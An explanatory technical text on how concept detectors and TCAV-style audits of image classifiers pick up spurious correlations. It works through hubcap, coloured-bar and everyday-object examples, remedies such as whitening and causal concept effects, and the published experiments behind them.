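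The idea that memorising examples is easy comes from Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. In their analysis, the classifier relies on the spurious feature because it is less noisy than the real one, whereas in the wheel example it does so because the spurious feature is larger. A classifier that uses the spurious feature has to memorise only the exceptions, while one that uses the noisy real feature has to memorise a fixed share of all the examples.

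This also explains why counting each bare wheel twenty times fails as a remedy. The max-margin solution depends on which photographs are in the set, not on how much each one counts. Sagawa and colleagues found that discarding ordinary examples until all the groups are the same size works better. They tried this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender. A large network trained on a balanced 3.4 per cent of the pictures had an error of 15.1 per cent on its worst group, compared with 25.6 per cent for a small network trained on all the pictures with the rare groups counted more heavily.

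A detector can also learn the hubcap when there are more photographs than activations. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 features each. One feature always matched the label, and a shortcut feature ten times as large matched it 90 per cent of the time. The classifier reached 100 per cent accuracy in training but less than 40 per cent on a test set in which the shortcut usually indicated the wrong label. They prove that this happens whenever the shortcut is large enough and few enough training examples contradict it, given enough examples and noise features.

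### Making every direction cost the same

Holstege and colleagues describe the preference for hubcaps in terms of variance. The covariance matrix of a set of activations has perpendicular directions of spread, its eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue λₖ is the variance along direction k. If cₖ is the detector's weight on direction k after rescaling that direction to a variance of 1, the squared length that training minimises is

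‖v‖² = Σ cₖ² / λₖ.

Using a direction with 25 times the variance therefore incurs one twenty-fifth of the penalty. The researchers call this the simplicity bias of the max-margin classifier, where a feature is simple if it lies along directions with large eigenvalues. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) instead defines simplicity by how briefly one can describe what a network has learned, and concludes that the preferred feature can change with the amount of training data.

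Holstege and colleagues propose whitening as a remedy. Before training the detector, the auditor centres the activations, rotates them onto the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that no direction is easier for the detector to use than another. The auditor doesn't need to know that hubcaps are a problem, or to label them.

They first tested it on simulated data much like the wheel example, with a real signal of size 1, a spurious signal of size 5, and noise with a typical total size of 20, spread over many activations. The two signals agreed in 90 per cent of the 1,000 training examples and in half of the test examples. Without whitening, accuracy fell as the number of noise activations grew. With whitening, accuracy was nearly perfect as long as there were fewer noise activations than examples, and beyond that point it was still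 much higher than without whitening.

They also prove a theorem for the case with more noise activations than examples. As both numbers grow in proportion, the whitened detector's weights converge to values that depend mostly on the real feature, however large the spurious signal is. For the signals in the simulation, the formulas give a weight of about 0.97 on the real feature, and the spurious feature adds about 0.02 to the score of an ordinary example. The theorem requires the two features to disagree in some examples.

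In the wheel example, whitening leaves the detector unchanged. When wheels and hubcaps always occur together, all the photographs lie on the line through (1, 5) and (−1, −5), and only that direction has any variance, about 26. Whitening shrinks the positives to 1 and the negatives to −1, training gives the direction a weight of 1, and converting back to the original activations gives (1, 5)/26, the same detector as before. If the two signals also varied a little, independently and in proportion to their size, the hubcap would no longer contribute 25 times as much as the wheel after whitening. The two would contribute equally, so the detector still would not favor the wheel.

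Whitening also leaves the memorising detector, (1, 4, 2)/21, unchanged, because whitening favours detectors that give every photograph the same margin and this one already does. The wheel-only detector does too, but it lies outside the directions in which these few photographs vary. Puli and colleagues prove that in their setting, with more examples than activations, only a detector that uses the real feature alone can give every example the same margin. Auditors, however, often have far fewer examples than activations.

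Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on real data by measuring accuracy in the worst group, such as waterbirds on land backgrounds. Whitening raised this accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on Waterbirds, a set of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and also significantly on CelebA. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where a classifier judges whether one sentence contradicts another and negation words are the spurious feature. Adding whitening to three existing remedies improved two of them on Waterbirds and changed little elsewhere. The smallest of these benchmarks has 4,795 training examples, so the results are weak evidence about detectors trained on 100 images.

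The researchers acknowledge that whitening assumes the spurious feature has the large variance. Negation words may not fit that description, and they may be partly needed to judge a contradiction. If the wheel signal had the larger variance, whitening would remove an advantage the auditor wanted to keep.

### Favourable conditions are not enough

A detector can use hubcaps even when the wheel signal is strong and separate from other signals. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) show this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They assume that the concept and its companion occupy separate activations, and that the concept's activations alone are enough to classify every training example correctly, so the companion can't improve training accuracy. The clean detector is the best one that uses only the concept's activations. They prove that if the companion predicts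 the concept correctly for the examples closest to the clean detector's boundary, a max-margin detector will give the companion some weight.

The proof works by tilting the clean detector slightly towards the companion. This moves the examples closest to the boundary further from it. The others start far enough away that they stay beyond the clean detector's margin even if the tilt brings them closer, so the tilted detector has a wider margin.

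A counterexample therefore has to be difficult. The bare wheel in the two-number model worked because its wheel signal was 1, the same as the other wheels', which put it among the photographs closest to the boundary. Suppose instead that it is an unusually clear picture of a wheel, (2, −5). The solution is then (2/3, 1/15), and the hubcap supplies a third of an ordinary wheel's score even though no photograph has a quirk for the detector to memorise. This detector still accepts ordinary bare wheels, so its fault is mild. The proof shows only that the companion gets some weight. How much it gets in practice has to be measured, as in the later case of 148 everyday objects.

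Kumar and colleagues tested the consequences on language models, using a method that erases a concept by repeatedly training a detector and deleting the direction it finds from the activations. If the detectors respond only to the concept, erasing it shouldn't reduce the accuracy of a classifier that doesn't use it. One of the classifiers they built recognised sentences containing a number word and ignored sentence length, which was the concept to be erased. Its accuracy eventually fell to 50 per cent, the same as guessing, and it fell faster when length and number words were more closely correlated.

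The final collapse is weak evidence by itself, since deleting enough directions destroys any classifier. The effect of the correlation is stronger evidence. On MultiNLI, erasing negation reduced the classifier to guessing at every level of correlation except zero. One published method treats a drop in accuracy as a sign that the network uses the concept, and an auditor who relied on that sign would have been wrong about all of these classifiers.

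### When the photographs cannot settle it

All the remedies so far need at least a few photographs that show a wheel without a hubcap or a hubcap without a wheel. If there are none, all detectors with v₁ + 5v₂ = 1 give the same score to any given training photograph. Besides the three in the table, these include (2, −1/5), in which a hubcap counts as evidence against a wheel. Another thousand photographs from the same source would not distinguish between these detectors. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls such a problem underspecified, meaning that several features each allow perfect accuracy on the training set and nothing in the set indicates which one to use.

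Training still has to produce one detector, and the built-in bias of the training procedure determines which one. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) reports an experiment on pictures of simple shapes in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label equally well. All three types of network relied mainly on colour, and two of them ignored the other features entirely.

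Sometimes the preference matches what the auditor meant. With a wheel signal of 5 and a hubcap signal of 1, the weights would be (5, 1)/26 and the detector would accept bare wheels. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) found something similar in networks that could recognise a handwritten digit either by its shape or by a planted pixel. The training method with the stronger simplicity bias did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature, and worse when the pixel was bright.

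Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, study a more general version of the problem, in which a model must recover the concepts behind a set of pictures using only the pictures and their class labels. They prove that, under certain conditions, comparing two classes is enough to separate the concepts found in only one of them from all the concepts of the other. In their example, sharks are predators with sleek bodies, turtles have shells, and both live in the ocean. The comparison separates "predator" and "sleek body" from "ocean" and "shell", but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it separates "predator" from "sleek body". Separating those two would take a third class, such as a predator with a bulky body. The same problem arises with wheels and hubcaps when every wheel has a hubcap and nothing else does.

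The missing information has to come from outside the original examples, but little may be needed. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes a method that uses unlabelled pictures from the setting where the classifier will work to find different features that could each explain the labels, then uses a few new labels to choose between them. An auditor who already had both a wheel detector and a hubcap detector could tell them apart with one photograph of a bare wheel. Training a wheel detector from scratch takes many more photographs, because the detector can memorise a few bare wheels and still rely on the hubcap.

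## Coloured bars: an audit that blames a feature the network ignores

A hubcap detector can also learn to respond to wheels. Suppose a network recognises cars by their wheels alone. An auditor who suspects a shortcut trains a hubcap detector on photographs in which nearly every hubcap is on a wheel. The detector responds partly to wheels, so the TCAV score for "hubcap" is high, and the auditor may retrain a network that had nothing wrong with it. An experiment with coloured bars seems to have produced this kind of false positive.

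Goyal, Shalit and Kim (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. Each image showed one bar, either red or green. In the training images, 90 per cent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 per cent of the vertical bars were green, so a network that used only colour would have been right nine times out of ten. The researchers then changed the colour of each bar in the test images and compared the network's outputs before and after. The average effect was zero, so they concluded that the network had learned to ignore colour. Yet the TCAV score for colour was 1.0, the highest possible.

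They also trained a network on images in which each class had equal numbers of red and green bars. Recolouring again had no effect, and this time the TCAV result also indicated that colour did not matter. Goyal and colleagues don't give the score. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) points out that a random direction should give a score of about 0.5, so a score of zero would not be neutral.

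But balancing the colours may not be enough. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with colour independent of orientation. Their network classified every test image correctly without relying on colour, but colour still passed the TCAV significance test in two of the three layers. When they retrained the vectors on resampled images, the scores for irrelevant concepts were usually near 0 or 1. A single score of 1.0 for a feature the network ignores could therefore be due to chance.

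Rane and colleagues provide better evidence that correlation matters. They also ran their comparison on simulated images, where they knew what each network used. When the correlation between influential concepts and concepts the network ignored rose from 0 to 0.6, linear detectors assigned 8 to 12 times as much importance to the ignored concepts.

### How a colour vector can point along orientation

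Goyal and colleagues attribute the score of 1.0 to the correlation between colour and class. They didn't test this explanation, and they don't say which images they used to train the colour vector. The explanation would work as follows if those images came from the same lopsided collection.

In a hypothetical layer with two units, the orientation unit is 1 for a vertical bar and −1 for a horizontal one, and the colour unit is 1 for green and −1 for red. Of 100 green bars, 90 are vertical and 10 are horizontal, so their average is (0.8, 1). The proportions are reversed for 100 red bars, so their average is (−0.8, −1). Subtracting the red average from the green one gives (1.6, 2), and dividing by the length gives a colour vector of about (0.62, 0.78).

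Since the network ignores colour, the gradient of its "vertical" score is (g, 0), with g positive. The rate of change along the colour vector is

S(x) = (g, 0) · (0.62, 0.78) = 0.62g,

which is positive for every vertical bar. The TCAV score for "green" is therefore 1.00, entirely because of orientation. Rane and colleagues describe this type of error as omitted-variable bias, a familiar problem in regression: if the analyst leaves out a variable that matters, a correlated variable gets the credit.

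The size of the tilt doesn't affect the TCAV score, which counts only the sign of S(x). If 51 of the 100 green bars were vertical and 51 of the red ones horizontal, the colour vector would be about (0.02, 1) and the score would still be 1.00. With perfect balance S(x) would be zero, and in a real network random variation in the sample would determine its sign. That may be why Schrouff and colleagues saw scores near 0 and 1. They proposed a score that accounts for the size of the effect, and colour scored close to zero on it. But they acknowledge that it still needs a sound concept vector, and confounding can distort the vector.

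A max-margin detector would avoid the tilt in this simple example, because the exceptions are as clear as the other bars. It might not in a real layer, because a network trained to report orientation probably has a stronger signal for orientation than for colour. Orientation would then have the same role as the hubcap in the two-feature model.

Another possible cause is that the network did use colour a little, and the TCAV score exaggerated this real effect. Goyal and colleagues measured how recolouring changed the network's probabilities, but a network that is almost certain of its answer can respond slightly to colour without a visible change in its probability. The TCAV score counts a slight response as much as a large one.

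If the tilt is the problem, the auditor can remove it by comparing green and red bars of the same orientation. Horizontal bars average (−1, 1) when green and (−1, −1) when red, so the colour vector becomes (0, 1) and S(x) becomes zero. For this reason, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) advises taking all the training images for such a vector from one class. *α-TCAV* (2026) describes a version for birds that averages the difference between positive and negative examples within each species. For hubcaps, the auditor would compare wheels that have them with wheels that don't.

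A common way to validate concept methods would miss this error. Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, pasted letters onto pictures of cars and planes and trained three networks, varying how often each letter appeared with cars. The measured importance of a letter changed as expected. But they audited each network on images with the same mix of letters as its training images, so a method that measured only the correlation in the audit images would also have passed. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) calls one of its own TCAV results circular because the concept images and the control labels had the same confounds.

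### Changing the colour and nothing else

Goyal and colleagues' recolouring test measures what they call the causal concept effect. For a concept C and a classifier f, it is

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)],

where E is an average over images I. The do-operator comes from the theory of causal inference. It means setting the concept by intervention while leaving everything else alone. For the concept "red", do(C = 1) means painting every bar red. Picking out the bars that are already red is a different operation, because it also picks out most of the horizontal ones.

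The table shows four invented bars and the probability of "horizontal" that two invented networks give each bar in either colour.

| Bar | Original colour | Network A, painted red | Network A, painted green | Network B, painted red | Network B, painted green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | Red | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Horizontal | Red | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Vertical | Green | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
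| Vertical | Green | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

Network A averages 0.50 when all the bars are red and 0.50 when they are all green, so its causal concept effect is 0. Network B averages 0.65 and 0.35, so its effect is 0.30. An auditor who only compares the originally red bars with the originally green ones gets 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94 for both networks, and can't tell that Network A ignores colour.

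*LIBERTy* (2026) uses the measure, together with a version for single examples, to test explanations of language models. The measure's value depends on which images are averaged, so the auditor should choose images like those whose classification needs explaining.

### Letting a generator do the recolouring

Few concepts in real photographs are as easy to change as the colour of a bar, so Goyal and colleagues trained a generator to produce the altered images. They used a conditional variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses an image into a short code and a decoder network rebuilds the image from that code. Both networks also receive the image's class and concept labels. The researchers could then decode the same code twice, once with the label "red" and once with "green", and compare the classifier's outputs on the two images.

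In one version they drew the codes at random and used only the decoder. In the other they encoded a real test image, decoded it with the opposite colour and compared the classifier's outputs for the decoded image and the original. The second version can measure the effect for a chosen set of images, such as those the classifier gets wrong.

The researchers tested both versions on bars and on photographs of bathrooms and showers with an object pasted in. The object always had the same size and position, so they could add or remove it and calculate the true effect on the "bathroom" output. "Simple comparison" below means comparing images that already have the object with images that don't.

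| Bathrooms with object | Showers with object | True effect | Decoder only | Encoder and decoder | Simple comparison | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.077 | 0.069 | 0.055 | 0.150 | 0.750 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.489 | 0.484 | 0.546 | 0.639 | 1.000 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.584 | 0.520 | 0.557 | 0.711 | 1.000 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.611 | 0.542 | 0.566 | 0.741 | 1.000 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.226 | 0.173 | 0.199 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

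Both generator estimates stay fairly close to the true effect, while the TCAV score is 1.000 for effects ranging from 0.226 to 0.611. Goyal and colleagues take this score to mean that the concept fully explains the classifier's decision. That interpretation seems unfair to TCAV, which measures how many images the classifier responds to the concept in, not how strongly it responds. The tests in which colour had no effect are stronger evidence against TCAV. In one, 60 per cent of the horizontal bars and 40 per cent of the vertical ones were red, and the TCAV score was 0.766 although the true effect was 0.000.

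The generator was less reliable on bars. When 99 per cent of the horizontal bars and 1 per cent of the vertical ones were red, the true effect was 0.585. The decoder alone gave an estimate of 0.592, but the encoder and decoder together gave 0.304. When half of the vertical bars were red instead, the true effect was about 0.4 and the estimate from the encoder and decoder was 0.041. An auditor with only that last estimate would probably have concluded that colour had little effect on the network, which in fact relied heavily on it.

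The main weakness is that the generator learns from the same confounded images as the classifier. If only 1 per cent of horizontal bars are green, it has few examples of green horizontal bars, and if there are none it has to extrapolate. It also learns concepts only from the labels it receives, so a generator trained on photographs labelled "wheel", nearly all showing hubcaps, may well remove the hubcap along with the wheel. The measured effect of "wheel" would then include the effect of the hubcap.

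Goyal and colleagues assume that no hidden confounder has much influence, and they acknowledge that this cannot be tested with statistics alone. They suggest two rough checks. Using the generator to change the class itself should produce a large effect, and using it to change a dummy concept assigned by coin toss should produce almost none. Failing either check is a bad sign, but a generator that removes hubcaps along with wheels could pass both.

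### Artefacts that nobody suspected

With the bars, the auditor knew to test for colour. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues also studied cases where the user doesn't know what to look for. Besides the bone-age networks described earlier, they tested networks that detect arthritis in knee X-rays and networks that distinguish ten breeds of dog. They planted the tag, stripes or blur in the training images of one class.

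The researchers confirmed each fault by adding the artefact to test images that the network had placed in other classes. A network counted as faulty if this moved more than 85 per cent of the images into the artefact's class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10 per cent for every artefact and class. As with the recoloured bars, they knew the right answer before they tried any explanation.

They tested TCAV, heatmaps from four other methods, and influence functions, which rank training images by how much each affected the network's error on a given test image. TCAV gave no warning about the bone-age networks when used with ordinary concepts, which were six regions of the hand and wrist that radiologists examine, with 325 images for each. Influence functions could reveal the tag, but only if the user started from a test image that had it and noticed that the top-ranked training images had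 it too.

Automatic concept discovery does not reliably solve this. One such method, ACE, cuts images into segments and uses them as candidate concepts. Adebayo and colleagues found that the cutting step isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

The heatmaps also raised false alarms. On tagged hand X-rays, the researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity measure on which two random images usually score well below 0.1. Networks that relied on the tag scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method. Normal networks, which did not rely on it, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. A user who saw the tag highlighted could easily have concluded that a normal network relied on it.

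TCAV raised fewer false alarms with the tag, but we can infer little from this about concepts that can't be added to or removed from an image. A tag is unusually easy to test because a researcher can paste it onto X-rays of any age group and so avoid linking it to one of them. Adebayo and colleagues don't report how their tag images were distributed across the age groups.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

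| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the TCAV scores rejected the faulty network. TCAV was therefore the most useful of the three kinds of explanation in this study, but only when someone already suspected the right artefact.

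### Correcting the concept labels

Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, change the concept labels and leave the images alone. They are concerned with confounders, such as the surroundings of a bird, that affect both the picture and the label an annotator gives it. They write the recorded concept label as

c = f₁(y) + h(u) + ε,

where f₁(y) is the part that depends on the class y, h(u) is the effect of the confounder u, and ε is noise. If u and ε are independent of the class, averaging over the images in each class gives

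E[c | y] = f₁(y) + constant.

The confounder now adds the same amount to every class, so it no longer distorts the differences between them. Bahadori and Heckerman replace each image's concept label with the average for its class, then train a concept bottleneck model on the averages. They suggest doing the same for TCAV. In causal inference, this is called using the class as an instrumental variable.

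On synthetic data that met the assumption, the corrected concepts were closer to the true ones. Without the correction, adding more data did not remove the bias. The next test used CUB-200-2011, which has 11,788 bird pictures labelled with 200 species and 312 attributes. One annotator had marked a pelagic cormorant's back as definitely green, apparently because of the colours and reflections in the picture. The species average for that attribute was 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the corrected model predicted 0.11.

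The correction raised the bottleneck model's top-5 accuracy (how often the right species was among its five best guesses) from 39.5 to 49.3 per cent. The average correlation between attributes predicted from the picture and attributes predicted from the species rose from 0.406 to 0.508. The second gain is weak evidence, because a model trained on species averages will agree better with the species. The averages also erase real differences within a species, such as those between male and female plumage.

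For the coloured bars, the correction would make the problem worse. It assumes that the confounder is independent of the class, but here the confounder is the class itself. The average value of "green" is 0.1 for horizontal bars and 0.9 for vertical ones, so the correction gives every vertical bar the label 0.9, whatever its colour. A linear detector fitted to these labels in the two-unit layer has the direction (1, 0), which represents only orientation. Likewise, if nearly all the car photographs in a collection show wheels and the other photographs show none, averaging the "wheel" labels by class would train a car detector.

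## 148 everyday objects: detectors trained without the object

Bars and pasted letters are easy to control, but auditors mostly work with ordinary photographs of everyday objects. For each of 148 such objects, including cars, dogs and buildings, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a detector on photographs that did not contain it. These detectors did nearly as well as normal ones. No published measurement seems closer to the hubcap example.

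The researchers used ResNet50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and photographs from Broden, which combines several labelled datasets and records which pixels belong to each object. For each object, they trained a standard detector by logistic regression on 50 photographs with the object and 50 without it, then tested it on 100 of each. The layer they used has far more activations than there were training photographs, and all 148 detectors classified their training photographs perfectly. Under these conditions, a detector can memorise a few exceptions and still use the companion feature, as the two-feature model showed.

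### Learning "horse" from photographs without horses

For "horse", the procedure goes like this:

1. Train a standard detector on 50 photographs with horses and 50 without.
2. Run it on more photographs without horses, and keep the ones it wrongly accepts until there are 50.
3. Train a new detector with those 50 false positives labelled "horse" and the original 50 horse-free photographs labelled "not horse".
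4. Test both detectors on the same held-out photographs, half of which show real horses.

Averaged over the 148 objects, the standard detectors were right 81 per cent of the time and the false-positive detectors 74 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The two vectors for each object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, on a measure where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. The detectors for "sink" and "toilet", objects that often share a room, had a similarity of only 0.44.

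The same thing would happen with the wheel detector from the first example, whose direction was (0.6, 0.8) on the rim and cap units. It wrongly accepts loose hubcaps, whose activations are (1, 5). A new detector trained on 50 loose hubcaps against the random photographs, which average (1, 1), has the direction (0, 1). This detector accepts every wheel with a hubcap, although its training set contained no wheels. Its cosine similarity to the original detector is 0.8.

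Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor measure of whether a detector has learned its concept, and the 74 per cent figure supports this well. They also conclude that the standard detectors get much of their accuracy from spurious correlations, which is harder to establish because the standard detector selected the false positives.

### What the overlap can prove

A detector's false positives tend to contain whatever it responds to, whether or not that feature is spurious. Suppose a wheel detector is pure, with the direction (1, 0) and a threshold of 2.5. It will still mistakenly accept some images, such as round clock faces with activations (3, 1). A new detector trained on 50 clock faces against the random photographs also has the direction (1, 0). The cosine similarity is 1, higher than in the hubcap case, even though neither detector uses hubcaps.

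The number alone doesn't show whether the shared feature is spurious, so someone has to look at the false positives. They suggested that the "building" detector relied on sky and the "car" detector on roads and buildings, which are not parts of those concepts. The false positives for "dog" shared the features of living animals. Being an animal is not a spurious feature of dogs by the researchers' criterion of causal necessity, so the detector's concept was incomplete rather than wrong.

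The two detectors also share their 50 negative photographs, and this makes their vectors more alike. A simple calculation shows how much it could matter. Let p, q and n be the average activations of the objects, the false positives and the shared negatives, all measured from the overall average. Suppose that the three groups differ only by chance. In a space with very many dimensions, p, q and n will then have about the same length ℓ and be nearly at right angles to each other. For detectors that use differences of averages, the cosine similarity is

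(p − n) · (q − n) / (‖p − n‖ ‖q − n‖) ≈ ℓ² / (√2 ℓ × √2 ℓ) = 1/2.

Two detectors that had learned nothing would therefore have a similarity of about 0.5. That isn't the right baseline for the real detectors, which had learned something, but the shared negatives probably account for part of the 0.62. The comparison with "sink" and "toilet" may be unfair for the same reason, if those two detectors had different negatives. A better control would be to train on 50 random horse-free photographs labeled "horse", but the paper doesn't report one.

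The accuracy of 74 per cent does not have this problem, since a detector trained on randomly chosen "horses" would score about 50 per cent. But it does depend on the labels. If annotators overlooked a car in the background, a "false positive" for "car" may show a car. When Ramaswamy and colleagues asked online participants which of eight concepts appeared in a photograph, the participants spotted 72 per cent of those present. Broden's annotators were presumably more careful, and missed objects are unlikely to explain most of the result.

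Other evidence supports this. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues generated pictures for the "car" detector, much as the Google engineers had done for dumbbells. The pictures contained vegetation and road, which faded when the researchers subtracted the direction shared with the false-positive detector.

### Three checks on a detector

The researchers propose three measurements to use alongside ordinary accuracy. For the most direct one, they cut the object out of each test photograph and put it on a random background that does not contain the concept. If x̃ᵢ is the altered version of photograph i, yᵢ is its correct label and d is the detector's answer, then

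hard accuracy = (number of photographs with d(x̃ᵢ) = yᵢ) / (number of photographs).

In a separate run, the standard detectors' accuracy fell from 0.829 to 0.551. The paper does not report missed objects and false alarms separately. If the detectors still rejected about 83 per cent of the photographs without the object, they recognised only about 27 per cent of the objects on new backgrounds.

The segmentation score measures how much of the evidence for a concept comes from the object itself. A late layer of ResNet50 is a coarse grid laid over the picture, with many activations (channels) at each position. The evidence at position p is

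φₚ = b/P + Σ v_{c,p} z_{c,p},

where P is the number of positions, z is the activation in channel c and v is the detector's weight on it. The constant b is spread evenly, so the φₚ add up to the detector's total score. Let φₚ⁺ be φₚ where it is positive and 0 elsewhere, and let mₚ be 1 inside the object and 0 outside. The segmentation score is

S = Σ mₚ φₚ⁺ / Σ φₚ⁺,

averaged over photographs. If the positive evidence for "car" is 3 on the bodywork, 1 on the wheels and 4 on the road, the score is 4/8, or 0.5.

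The standard detectors scored 0.161, so about five-sixths of their positive evidence came from outside the object. The score depends on the object's size, though. If a lamp fills 15 per cent of a picture, evidence spread evenly over the picture scores 0.15. Each position in a late layer also draws on a wide area around it, so evidence just beside a car may come from the car. The score is therefore more useful for comparing detectors on the same photographs than for judging one alone.

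The third check, augmentation robustness, measures how stable the detector is when an edit leaves the concept unchanged. Let Δz be the change in activations when the auditor mirrors the picture, say, or removes its colour. With v scaled to length 1,

R = 1 − average of |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖.

A score of 1 means the edit has no effect along the concept vector. The standard detectors scored 0.989 for mirroring, 0.982 for removing colour, 0.978 for adding noise and 0.938 for replacing the background.

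These scores are less reassuring than they look. For a vector pointing in a random direction in d dimensions, the average of |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖ is about √(2/(πd)). With 10,000 activations, such a vector would score 0.992 on every edit, higher than the standard detectors score on any of them. The formula also divides by the size of the change, so a drastic edit can change the detector's output a lot and still get a high score, which is how robustness can be 0.938 even when accuracy falls to 0.551.

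### Detectors trained on outlines

The researchers compared several ways of finding the vector. The difference-of-averages detector is the simple one from the first worked example. The outline detector learns from the objects' recorded outlines, so that its evidence falls inside them. The mixed detector is halfway between the standard vector and the outline vector. Each detector also has a pooled version, which gives a channel the same weight wherever in the picture it is active.

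| Detector | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on new backgrounds | Share of evidence inside the object | Robustness to new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Standard, pooled | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Difference of averages | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Difference of averages, pooled | 0.823 | 0.539 | 0.155 | 0.913 |
| Outline | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.990 |
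| Outline, pooled | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 | 0.993 |
| Mixed | 0.831 | 0.571 | 0.193 | 0.957 |
| Mixed, pooled | 0.848 | 0.586 | 0.205 | 0.968 |

The outline detectors do best on new backgrounds, but an auditor choosing by ordinary accuracy would reject them. The highest figure in that column is still only 11 percentage points above guessing. The outline detectors lead in the fourth column, as expected, because they were trained for it. They also have biases. The one for "car" responded mainly to shiny metal, so it might do badly on a matt car.

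Pooling helped nearly everywhere and requires nothing extra. An auditor with no outlines to train on could use the pooled standard detector and lose little accuracy. Differences of averages did worst on new backgrounds, and adding training photographs did not improve their accuracy, though it did improve the standard and outline detectors. If 99 of 100 examples contain a spurious feature, the one exception barely changes the average.

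None of these checks would expose the wheel detector that learned hubcaps. Cutting out a wheel and putting it in a meadow moves the hubcap too. Because the hubcap lies inside the wheel's outline, evidence from it counts as evidence from the wheel. Mirroring the image doesn't remove the hubcap either. The researchers designed the checks for backgrounds because their pictures had shown the problem there. But they point out that the difficult test cases need not involve backgrounds, so these could include the bare wheels of a crossed test set.

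### Is it the background or the pasting?

A horse cut out of a field and pasted into a kitchen is in an unusual setting, and the picture also has hard edges and mismatched lighting. Either the setting or these editing artifacts could have caused the fall from 0.829 to 0.551.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, separated the effect of pasting from the effect of the background for whole classifiers. They sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as "dog" and "vehicle", and pasted each object onto a background from another picture of the same class or from a picture of a random class. Pasting damages both versions, but only the random-class background is uninformative about the object's class.

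| Classifier | Original pictures | Background of the same class | Background of a random class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% |

The classifier trained on all of ImageNet, the type Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues examined, lost 13.9 of the 19.9 points before the background's class changed. The other classifier lost only 6.4 of 20.7 points before that change. If the concept detectors' loss of 28 points divided in similar proportions, misleading backgrounds would account for roughly 8 to 19 points. This is a rough guess, since a detector trained on 100 photographs may react to pasting quite differently from a classifier trained on a million.

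Newer evidence confirms that the mismatch itself lowers accuracy. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects onto 1,137 real backgrounds, from which they had removed the original object, and varied how closely the two were related. They measured relatedness by how similarly ten trained classifiers represent the two classes. In all 35 models they tested, accuracy fell as the pairings became less related, by 9 to 19 percentage points from the closest to the most distant. Every picture in this comparison contained a pasted object, so pasting alone can't explain the decline. The decline also persisted when they accounted for the sharpness of the edges.

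The table of detectors also hints that pasting did not simply ruin the objects. All the detectors faced the same kind of pasted pictures, yet the outline detectors, which had the lowest ordinary accuracy, ranked highest. If pasting had only ruined the objects, the ranking would probably have stayed roughly the same. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did not report a version of Xiao and colleagues' control for concept detectors, in which each horse would be pasted into another horse's field.

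*On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors that mark the region an object occupies, for over 50 concepts in seven networks. It compared their scores on objects pasted onto one type of background with their scores on objects pasted onto all types. The score was the area shared by the marked and true regions, divided by the total area the two cover. For "boat", it was 38 per cent lower than average among machinery and 21 per cent higher on open land. For "cat", it was 8 per cent higher indoors.

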